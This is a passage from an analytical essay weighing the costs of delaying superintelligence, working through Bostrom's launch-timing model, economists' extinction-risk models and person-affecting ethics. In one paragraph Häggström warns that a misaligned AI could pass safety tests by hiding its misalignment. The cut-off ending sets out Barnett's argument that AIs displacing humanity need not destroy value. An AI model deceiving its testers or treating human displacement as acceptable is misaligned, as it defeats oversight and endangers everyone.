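People who expect explosive growth should therefore expect a delay to forfeit about eight times as much output as Furman should. But many of them also expect AI to become powerful enough to be dangerous, and if they are right, a delay may also be more valuable.

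A slowdown that ended the data-centre boom would have a separate, quicker effect on growth. In Furman's simulation, losing both the boom and the rise in AI share prices would cut US growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, far short of a recession. Pacing might not end the boom, since companies would still want chips to run the models they already have. Furman told 冯 that companies use only a small fraction of what existing models can do. If so, they could keep raising productivity during a short pause, and the loss would be smaller than in the table.

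## When to launch superintelligence if only people alive now count

A slowdown loses lives and output, but it may also give researchers time to make superintelligence less likely to kill everyone. Bostrom measures both effects in expected years of life for people who already exist, leaving out future generations. When readers on the forum LessWrong attacked that choice, he replied that he would not defend it as the correct moral view, only as a possible part of one.

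### The surgery analogy

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette, which anyone can survive by refusing to play. Bostrom prefers to compare it to heart surgery. A patient with advanced coronary artery disease can expect to live several more months without a bypass. His risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up. The operation might kill him, but if it works, he gets many more years in better health. If he waits, a more skilful surgeon might become available, but he might die first.

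The analogy correctly implies that refusing to act is not safe. AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in the title of their book that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

The heart surgery analogy is less helpful about urgency. The patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years, by Bostrom's estimate, and can wait much longer for a better surgeon. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström also makes the moral objection that Bostrom never mentions the patients' consent.

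### Launch now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people either launch superintelligence today or never do. Without it they live another 40 years on average. A successful launch ends ageing and gives them about 1,400 years, but there is a probability *x* that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Both limits rise if life after the launch would also be better:

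| Quality of life after launch | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if people then live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom told one commenter that the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. The figure also assumes that the choice is final. A patient might accept an operation with a 90 percent risk of death if the alternative were never having it, but a patient who can wait should ask whether the risk will be lower next year.

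### Choosing a date

The timing formula uses these quantities:

- *t* is the number of years until launch.
- *m*₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, 1/40 a year.
- *m*₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400 a year.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that chance. If each year's work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk, then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm.

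If *g* is 10 percent, *r* is about 0.105, and a 20 percent risk falls to 18 percent after one year and 16.2 percent after two.

A person's expected years of life are the years before the launch plus the years after it, if she survives both the wait and the launch:

*E*(*t*) = (1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

This total is highest when a little more waiting would gain exactly as much as it lost. Setting the slope of *E* to zero gives the best launch date,

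*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the result is negative, the best date is today.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent and falls each year by 10 percent of its current value. The expression in square brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243, or 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing by 0.105 gives a best wait of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the expression is 2.68, its logarithm is 0.987, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

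The same formula can be written as a threshold. People should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

and then launch. With 10 percent progress a year, the threshold is 18.6 percent wherever the risk began. A risk of 20 percent is nearly there already, while a risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall that far. If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the threshold is 97 percent, as in the choice between now and never.

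Bostrom gives the best delay for many combinations of risk and progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

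(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader who recoded the model spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long waits make sense only when the danger is high and safety work is fairly slow. Researchers soon finish most of the work if it goes quickly, so there is little reason to keep waiting. If the work makes almost no progress, people die during the wait while the launch becomes barely safer.

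The exact launch date has little effect on life expectancy. In the case with 20 percent risk, launching today gives an expected 1,120 years of life, waiting the ideal 8 months gives 1,121, and waiting ten years gives about 1,023. The reader who found the error, in the comments on Bostrom's paper, also asked what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. The 8-month wait became 11 years. A small concern for people not yet born can therefore greatly lengthen the wait, because a decade's delay reduces life expectancy so little.

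The answer also depends on what a successful launch would achieve. If it gave people 60 years instead of 1,400, the best wait in the same case would be almost 11 years. If it had a one in ten chance of giving them 1,400 years and otherwise changed nothing, the best wait would be 2.8 years. The 8-month figure therefore doesn't apply if superintelligence would cure many diseases but not stop ageing.

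### Binder's earlier model

Bostrom cites a 2021 forerunner, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. It weighs *state risk*, the danger that builds up while humanity remains vulnerable to threats such as war, against *transition risk*, the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe launch equals the yearly background hazard.

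Binder's model uses nearly the same mathematics as Bostrom's, but its background hazard is a danger to humanity as a whole. If that hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work removes 10 percent of the transition risk each year, people should wait until the transition risk is about 0.9 percent. Starting from 20 percent, that takes 29 years. Bostrom gets 8 months because he uses the chance that an individual dies, which is much higher than the chance that humanity dies out.

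### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds several complications to the basic model. These are the best waits when safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year:

| Assumptions | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A year of life counts the same whenever it comes | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| The same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
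| The same discount and better life, with aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting future years justifies a longer wait because it reduces the value of a successful launch. At 3 percent a year, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth only about 33 years now, and the 40 years expected without one are worth about 18. Success would then offer less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to 44 percent. The undiscounted figures are therefore irrelevant to readers who care much more about the next few decades than about the year 3000.

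A better life after launch makes the best launch date earlier again, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, people who discount at 3 percent and expect 10 percent safety progress a year should not launch while the risk is above 34 percent, because waiting would improve their chance of reaching that life.

Aversion to risk pushes the date back. Few people would flip a coin that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this reluctance by raising a person's total discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a figure based on studies in health economics. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The limit on acceptable risk in the simplest model would still be about 93 percent. It is hard to know whether a power that fits ordinary choices about health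 also applies to a life of 1,400 years, since nobody has had to make a choice involving so long a life.

### Why the model favours speed first and a pause later

So far the model has treated safety progress as steady. Bostrom then splits time into the years before AGI exists and a pause between the arrival of AGI and its full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, because researchers can finally study the system that matters and use it to help them. Later they run out of easy problems. One of his scenarios has these rates:

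| Period | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Share of remaining risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| Start of the pause | 3.6 months | 70% | 30% |
| Next year | 1 year | 25% | 25% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% | 23% |
| Any later time | No limit | 2% | 2% a year |

On these numbers, less than four months of work with a finished AGI reduces the risk more than five years of work beforehand does. With the discount, better life and risk aversion already described, the best pause is about 9 months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent.

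If people can also control how fast AGI arrives, the best plan in both cases is to get it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than if they had waited the full five years for AGI and not paused. At 80 percent risk, the best plan is instead to take the full five years and then pause for 2.2 years. Bostrom's general advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to slow down.

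Bostrom would give researchers about as much extra time as Amodei wants for alignment, but he would put most of it after AGI exists.

The idea that researchers learn more from a real system is plausible, and Amodei makes a similar point about the weak models of 2023. The lengths of the pauses are much less informative. Waits of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur throughout Bostrom's results because he assumes that safety progress slows down at those points. If the first burst of rapid progress lasted a year, many of the recommended pauses would be longer.

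The advice to hurry depends on two further assumptions. One is that all the AI risk comes at the moment of launch, so the years before it are safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a danger that builds up as capability grows. On its fastest path, the danger per unit of time rises so steeply that a month at the final rate would carry about a 70 percent risk of catastrophe. If something like that is right, developers could lose control before launch. Bostrom suggests a single moment of launch only as a simplification, and he expects the basic trade-off to hold if the launch is more gradual.

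The other assumption is that someone can pause after reaching AGI. Bostrom writes that the leading developer is ahead by a few months. A developer who raced to AGI and then stopped for 1.3 years would probably lose that lead before the pause was over, unless its rivals stopped too. Without an agreement to stop together, hurrying could bring AGI sooner without the pause that was supposed to follow.

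### Testing before the launch

A fixed launch date doesn't account for what researchers learn while they wait. In Bostrom's last model, they don't know how dangerous the new AGI is, and its initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. They test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The probability that it fails a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 16 percent risk passes 84 percent of the time.

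The first test comes about two months into the pause, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, researchers should lower their estimate of the risk to about 24 percent, and if it fails, they should raise it to about 64 percent. Bostrom calculates the best policy by working backwards from later decisions to earlier ones. The policy is to launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures.

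Testing can lengthen or shorten the average pause. If AGI is five years away and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year until then, testing extends the pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If AGI is available now, and safety work also removes 10 percent of the risk each year in the later part of the pause, testing shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and the average risk rises slightly. The overall benefit of testing never exceeds 4 percent in Bostrom's scenarios, partly because he assumes weak, infrequent tests.

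These tests would be far less useful if the most dangerous systems could pass them by deception. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may be aware enough of its situation to hide its misalignment or its intelligence, and he sees early evidence of such awareness in current systems. Each false pass would lead to an earlier launch in the cases where researchers most needed more time.

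### The same model with real death rates

Bostrom gets his 40 years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. That is a reasonable average, but the constant hazard wrongly implies that 22 percent of people will die within ten years, instead of about 8 percent.

Bostrom notes that the young can afford to wait longer than the old, but he keeps the constant hazard in his main calculations. His readers on LessWrong argued mostly about ethics and did not raise the problem either. The next table corrects it using the death rates estimated earlier for people alive today. It shows the chance that an average person survives both the wait and the launch, when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of itself each year:

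| Wait | Risk at launch | Chance of surviving both, constant hazard | Chance of surviving both, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 years | 11.8% | 78% | 85% |
| 10 years | 7.0% | 72% | 86% |
| 20 years | 2.4% | 59% | 81% |
| 40 years | 0.3% | 37% | 60% |

A ten-year wait cuts the average person's chance of survival from 80 to 72 percent with the constant hazard, but raises it to 86 percent with real death rates. At those rates, even a 20-year wait is slightly better than launching today.

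The best dates move a long way too. To find them, replace *m*₀ with the actual yearly risk of death among people alive now, which starts at about 0.75 percent and climbs to roughly 1.1 percent after 20 years as they age:

| Assumptions | Initial risk | Best wait, constant hazard | Best wait, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 20% | 8 months | About 9.5 years |
| No discounting | 50% | 9.4 years | About 17 years |
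| 3% discount, life twice as good | 20% | None | About 2 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good | 50% | 6.7 years | About 10.5 years |

The correction makes less difference in the last two rows because death is no longer the only reason to hurry. People who discount the future also dislike waiting for a better life, however young they are.

All these figures assume that a successful launch would make everyone biologically young. If superintelligence brought only ordinary cures, people who died during the wait would lose fewer years on average, and the best wait would be even longer. The figures are also averages across people whose interests conflict, since a very old person would do better with an early launch.

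This correction doesn't undermine Bostrom's method or his conclusion that waiting for near-perfect safety would be a mistake for people alive now. But it considerably weakens his result that delays should usually be short. At moderate risk and moderate safety progress, most of that result came from overestimating how many young people die.

### What a year's delay has to buy

The break-even risk reduction for people alive now follows from the same reasoning. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *L* the years of life that a successful launch would give each survivor, and *d* the share of people who would die during a one-year delay. Launching today gives an expected (1 − *p*)*L* years. If the delay lowers the risk by *b*, launching next year gives about

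1 + (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + *b*)*L*,

where the 1 is the year that people live before the launch. The two are equal when *b* is approximately

*d*(1 − *p*) − 1/*L*.

The first term is the loss from people who die waiting and would have survived a launch today. The second is a small credit for the extra year. With *L* at 1,400, the results are:

| Risk of launching today | Break-even fall in risk, constant hazard | Break-even fall in risk, real death rates |
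|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.3 points | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 1.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 80% | 0.4 points | 0.1 points |

The "points" are percentage points of extinction risk, so when the risk is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 19.5 percent. A smaller reduction is enough to justify the delay when the initial risk is higher.

This explains the 8-month answer. Safety progress of 10 percent a year lowers a 20 percent risk by 2 points in the first year, barely more than the 1.9 points needed to justify waiting under the constant hazard. With real death rates, the same reduction is almost four times what is needed.

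If Amodei is right that two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, the delay easily passes this test. Halving a 20 percent risk would lower it by 10 percentage points, and a two-year delay needs to lower it by only about 1. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would have to lower it by about 0.06 points. These thresholds assume that each week of delay to AI delays the benefits to patients by a full week. If it delays them by only half a week, the yearly threshold at 20 percent risk falls to about 0.2 points.

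Forecasters at the AI Futures Project assume a much higher level of danger. They estimate a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and 40 percent if companies must first present a *safety case*, a documented argument that a system is safe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats that requirement as equivalent to a 12-month pause. On those figures, the pause would reduce the risk by 35 percentage points, while a reduction of about 0.1 points would be enough to make it worthwhile for people alive today. The estimates are judgements, and equating the requirement with a pause is a modelling choice, but the pause would still be worthwhile if it achieved a hundredth of the estimated reduction.

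A pause that achieved nothing would fail the test at every risk level in the table. If only people alive now count, the argument for a slowdown therefore depends on researchers making real progress during it.

### Whether the rule would lead to extinction

A seemingly moderate rule would accept up to 1 percentage point of extinction risk to save a year, which is between the two estimates for a 20 percent risk. If people took a 1 percent risk every year for a century, their chance of extinction would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). At half a percent a year, it would be 39 percent.

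One commenter on Bostrom's paper similarly objected that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The calculation is correct, but it does not describe what the rule allows if superintelligence works as hoped. People accept the risk because 0.75 percent of them would die during a year's wait, before they could become young again. They can escape from ageing only once, so they should accept a risk that high only once. After a successful launch, only about 0.07 percent would die each year, so speeding up some later invention by a year could justify a risk of at most 0.07 percent. Even if people accepted that much risk every year, the chance of extinction over a century would be about 7 percent.

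The objection is much stronger if new systems keep failing to end ageing. Suppose developers release a more powerful system every year, each with a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and each time they say that this one will end ageing. People who believed them would accept the full risk every year. To avoid this, they would have to multiply the value of ending ageing by the chance that the next system would do it. If that chance were one in ten, the acceptable risk would fall to a tenth or less. Earlier generations would have refused most of their gambles for the same reason, because their chances of immortality were close to zero.

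A defender of the rule could also point out that a catastrophe in 90 years would kill very few of the people alive today. But it would kill everyone alive at the time, and their deaths would count when they applied the same rule. Each population could choose reasonably for itself while the dangers added up across generations. Only someone who also counts people not yet born has a reason to object to the whole series of choices in advance.

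Another commenter had the opposite worry, that nobody would ever launch if the model gave a wait of three years today and the same wait when next year's population ran it again. New births do lengthen the wait, because they keep the population young. If they held the yearly risk of death at 0.75 percent, the wait would rise from 9.5 years to about 11. But the wait ends if safety work succeeds, because each new calculation starts from a lower risk from launching. After a year of 10 percent progress, a 50 percent risk falls to 45 percent, and the wait falls from 9.4 years to 8.4. If researchers keep expecting 10 percent progress but make none, the calculated wait will stay at 9.4 years.

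## How much extinction risk growth models accept

Bostrom's timing model counts years of life, adjusted for quality. Economists who study growth usually start from consumption, meaning what people buy and use in a year, and ask how much extinction risk a richer future is worth. The acceptable chance of extinction in their models ranges from less than a thousandth of a percent to over 90 percent, depending mostly on a few assumptions about money, death and time.

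### When Jones's planner switches AI off

The best-known of these models is in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. In it, a *social planner* decides for everybody and wants the greatest total well-being. The planner has an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year it runs, with a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone, and chooses only how many years to run it. To keep the algebra simple, the model assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

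If *g* is the growth rate and *δ* the yearly risk, *T* years of AI multiply consumption by exp(*gT*) and leave a survival chance of exp(−*δT*). The planner wants the largest value of

exp(−*δT*) × *u*(*c*),

where *u*(*c*) is the well-being that people get from consumption *c*, and death counts as zero. One more year of AI is worth running as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. The two balance when

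*u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *u*′(*c*) is the well-being from a little extra consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For Americans today it is about 6, because US policy values a year of life at around $250,000 and the average person consumes around $40,000.

With 10 percent growth and 1 percent risk, the right side is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. At 2 percent risk, the right side is only 5, so the planner never switches the AI on.

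How rich people must become depends on how fast extra money loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number, *γ*. At *γ* = 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. At higher values the curve bends more sharply and has a ceiling. With today's consumption set at 1, Jones's results are:

| *γ* | Well-being | Consumption when AI stops | Years of AI | Total extinction risk |
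|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln *c* | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 7 − 1/*c* | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

With logarithmic well-being, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. This value reaches 10 only when *c* is exp(4), or about 55. With *γ* = 2, the value is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.6.

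Most estimates based on people's behaviour put *γ* above 1, which favours the cautious rows. In slides, Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV, an example of how extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, and wonders whether entrepreneurs are less averse to risk than other people.

### Why longer lives justify more risk than larger incomes

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single chance that everyone dies at launch. If they survive, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent for good. These are the highest risks at which launching beats never having the AI:

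| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At *γ* = 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7, so even infinite wealth would raise its value by only a sixth. Ordinary growth would eventually produce most of that increase.

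Extra years of life have no such ceiling. Jones assumes that AI cuts mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also discounts the future by 1 percent a year, so the present value of a life rises from 50 years (1/0.02) to about 67 (1/0.015). A planner who cared only about this gain would accept a 25 percent risk of extinction (1 − 50/67), which accounts for nearly all of the 26.5 and 29 percent in the table. Jones says that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", since each person can die of cancer or of AI and only the total chance matters.

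### Giving up 87.5 percent of consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, reach much more cautious results. In their main case, AI takes over the economy and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 percent a year, *γ* is 1.5, and the planner discounts the future at 3 percent. The planner would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. (One passage of the paper prints 0.0028 percent, but its table and discussion give 0.28.)

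The same planner would also accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At a 3 percent discount rate, everything after year 196 has a weight of exp(−0.03 × 196), which is again 0.28 percent. Anyone who shares Parfit's objection to discounting future deaths has reason to distrust both figures.

Their most striking result uses logarithmic well-being instead. To avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of all consumption every year, forever. If *p* is the risk, *ρ* the discount rate and *C* today's consumption as a multiple of the level at which life is worth nothing, the share that the planner would give up is

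1 − exp(−*p*(ln *C* + *g*/*ρ*)).

Here *p* is 0.1 and *g*/*ρ* is 10. The published results imply that ln *C* is about 10.8, so the share is 1 − exp(−2.08), or 87.5 percent. At 10 percent growth, the share would be 76 percent.

The sacrifice would cut people's starting consumption to an eighth of today's level, but 30 percent growth would bring it back to today's level in about seven years. On the same assumptions, the planner would be willing to postpone the whole boom by about eight years if that removed the 10 percent risk.

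But if the only choice were between risky AI and no AI, this planner would accept a 45 percent chance of extinction. The two results are consistent because a planner can be willing to pay a great deal for safe AI and still prefer risky AI to none.

The 0.28 percent limit is much less robust than the 87.5 percent limit, because it depends on an implausible value of life. Growiec and Prettner set well-being at zero when consumption falls to about 1/47,000 of today's, or roughly a dollar a year for someone who now spends $47,000. With *γ* at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. Jones values it at 6 years of consumption. Using Jones's value raises the 0.28 percent limit to about 16 percent, but lowers the 87.5 percent limit only to 80 percent.

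### One launch under different assumptions

Suppose AI is ready today and has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone. If it doesn't, growth rises from 2 to 10 percent. The discount rate is 1 percent, mortality is another 1 percent, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The table applies Jones's second model to this launch, and adds Bostrom's basic model for comparison:

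| Assumptions | Highest risk accepted, now or never | Best wait if safety work continues |
|---|---|---|
| *γ* = 1 | 36% | 12 years |
| *γ* = 1, AI halves mortality | 59% | 7.5 years |
| *γ* = 2 | 4.9% | 30 years |
| *γ* = 2, AI halves mortality | 29% | 13 years |
| *γ* = 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's value of life | 0.18% | 65 years |
| Bostrom, constant hazard | 97% | 8 months |
| Bostrom, real death rates | 97% | 9.5 years |

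If AI must be launched now or never, a planner with *γ* = 1 launches it, and one with *γ* = 2 refuses unless AI also makes people live longer. If waiting is possible and makes AI safer, all the planners wait, all but one of them for years. The planner who would accept a 36 percent risk in the now-or-never case waits until the risk is below 6 percent.

If safety work did not reduce the risk, the contradiction would return. Every planner whose risk limit is above 20 percent would launch today, and the others would never launch.

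Jones leaves delay out of his calculations, though he notes that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. An extension of his paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from running AI by 5 or 10 percent. With 30 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk, the pause helped only when the well-being gained from extra consumption diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut. This is weaker evidence against pausing than it seems, because a planner for whom those gains diminish quickly would run the AI only briefly, leaving little risk for a pause to cut. A correction from August 2025 also says that the post's original code got the ideal pause lengths wrong, and that new code finds worthwhile pauses it had missed.

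Waiting could also increase the total risk. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) argue in *Existential risk and growth* that faster progress can lower it, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology and richer people are willing to sacrifice more for safety. They acknowledge that this may not hold if policy is bad enough or if acceleration itself adds enough danger. A race to build AI that nobody can control might well be such a case.

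The acceptable risk also depends on when the growth arrives. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that "weak links", tasks that still need people, will slow the growth but may bring the dangers sooner, since an attacker needs to break only one link. He and Christopher Tonetti estimate that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, according to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. If the danger came today and the faster growth 75 years later, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 36 to 11 percent with *γ* = 1, and from 4.9 to 0.25 percent with *γ* = 2.

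### How future people change the answer

Counting future people usually favours caution, and it does in Jones's model if AI only makes people richer. With *γ* = 2 and infinite consumption, putting much more weight on the future lowers the acceptable extinction risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. But if AI also halves mortality, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent.

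Jones gives a simpler example to explain why. Suppose the same number of people are born every year forever, and AI would double how long they live. The future would then contain twice as many years of life, so a total utilitarian who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

This result depends on the assumption that people who refuse the gamble never find another way to live longer. Suppose humanity has a million years ahead of it and would double lifespans anyway after 1,000 years of careful work. Launching today would then add only the first 1,000 years of longer lives, and the acceptable risk would fall from 50 percent to 0.05 percent.

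Jones's planner also treats a tenth of the population dying as equivalent to a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. He concedes that many people would see a difference. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one reason to treat them differently, which is that births can replace individuals but not a species. A selfish person discounts the future by the chance of dying plus the chance of extinction. A family of constant size that cares equally about all its generations discounts only by the chance of extinction.

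Paradoxically, a higher extinction risk weakens the incentive to protect the future, because it makes the future worth less. If the risk is 1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last 100 years, and cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 11 years. If the risk is 10 percent a year, the same cut adds about five weeks. This applies to a danger that continues every year. For a single dangerous launch, the gain from removing a percentage point of risk does not shrink as the total risk rises.

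### What to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks what safety is worth. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent.

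In his main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, half of it is removable, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best amount to spend in the model is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, or 29.5 percent if one future generation also counts. Across 10 million simulations with other values, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

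Those percentages look too high. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' income. By Jones's own figures, removing the entire 1 percent risk is worth only about 1.2 years' income, and this spending removes a third of it. The formula in the March 2025 draft counts the benefit of ten years of spending on safety work but appears to count the cost of only one. With the full cost included, the best level of spending in the main case would be zero, because that case assumes that even the first dollars achieve very little.

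Gilson (2026) reports Jones's view that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing extinction risk from AI. That is about $8,600 per person over a decade. At $10 million per life, the spending is worthwhile if it lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.09 percentage points. If the risk is 10 percent, the spending would need to remove less than a hundredth of it.

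This argument does not depend on concern for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that democratic governments could not act on longtermism's more extreme demands, which would require huge sacrifices from people alive now.

A planner would weigh all of these costs, but AI companies decide when to launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two developers in which a catastrophe ruins both. If launching costs 10, each developer would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of success is 90 percent, a developer who counts only its own losses will launch for a prize of at least (10 + 0.1 × 100)/0.9, or about 22. A planner who counts both developers' losses would require at least (10 + 0.1 × 200)/0.9,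 or about 33. If the prize is between 22 and 33, even a developer who fully accounts for its own risk will launch when the planner would not.

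## Whether people alive now have the stronger moral claim

Whether delaying AI is worthwhile depends on whose losses count. If only people alive today count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers a 20 percent risk of extinction by about half a percentage point. A total utilitarian, who also counts everyone who might ever live, would accept the same delay for a reduction of only about one in a billion. This gap comes from a disagreement about whether people who may never exist have any claim on us, so better forecasts could not close it.

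### Versions of the person-affecting view

In *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), the philosopher Jan Narveson examined the idea that someone ought to be born because they would be happy. He objected that people who don't exist are not a special kind of people. Decades later, he said his main point was that utilitarians have to make people happy, but don't have to make happy people.

Parfit, in *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, described this as a choice between two principles. The impersonal principle tells us to increase happiness. The person-affecting principle tells us to do what affects people for the better, which leaves open which people it covers. Philosophers have answered in several ways:

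- *Presentism*: only people alive now count.
- *Necessitarianism*: only people who will exist whatever we choose count.
- *Comparativism*: in a comparison of two outcomes, everyone who exists in both counts, because one outcome can be better or worse for them than the other.

The three views lead to almost the same answer for a short delay, but their answers differ more if the delay lasts decades. About 3.25 billion of the 9.67 billion people alive in 2050 will have been born after 2025. A catastrophe in 2050 would kill them all, but a presentist deciding in 2025 would count only the other 6.4 billion. A necessitarian would also count children who would be born with or without a slowdown, mostly those born soon after it began.

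Comparativism differs from necessitarianism when there are more than two options. Suppose governments can let AI develop at full speed, pace it until 2035, or pace it until 2040. A girl born in 2030 would exist under both pacing plans, because they are identical until 2035, but almost certainly not at full speed. A necessitarian ignores her interests because she would not exist under all three options, while a comparativist counts them when choosing between the two plans, so if the longer plan would deprive her of a cure, that is a reason against it. Comparativism seems more sensible here.

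All three views assume that nobody benefits from being born. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, note that philosophers disagree about this. If existing can be better for someone than never existing, a person-affecting view can count future generations and may end up close to total utilitarianism.

Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem* describes a case that is awkward for all three views. A carbon policy would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now, but trillions of people two centuries later would have much better lives. The policy would also change which people are born, so none of those future people would be better off than they would otherwise have been. On all three views, the policy therefore seems to be only a loss. The same is true of an AI slowdown meant to improve life in 2200. Anyone who finds that conclusion absurd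 has to give future people some moral weight.

### Barnett's first argument: AIs could take humanity's place

Matthew Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, has made three separate arguments against letting the far future decide the matter. The first is the source of the earlier comparison between an asteroid and an AI takeover:

1. The usual utilitarian case for delay is that extinction would destroy the enormous value of the long-term future.
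2. AIs that killed or displaced humanity could still build a civilisation across the galaxies.
3. Nobody has given good evidence that the lives in it would be worth less than human lives.
4. So an impartial utilitarian cannot assume that a takeover would destroy that value, and people who do assume it are favouring their own species.

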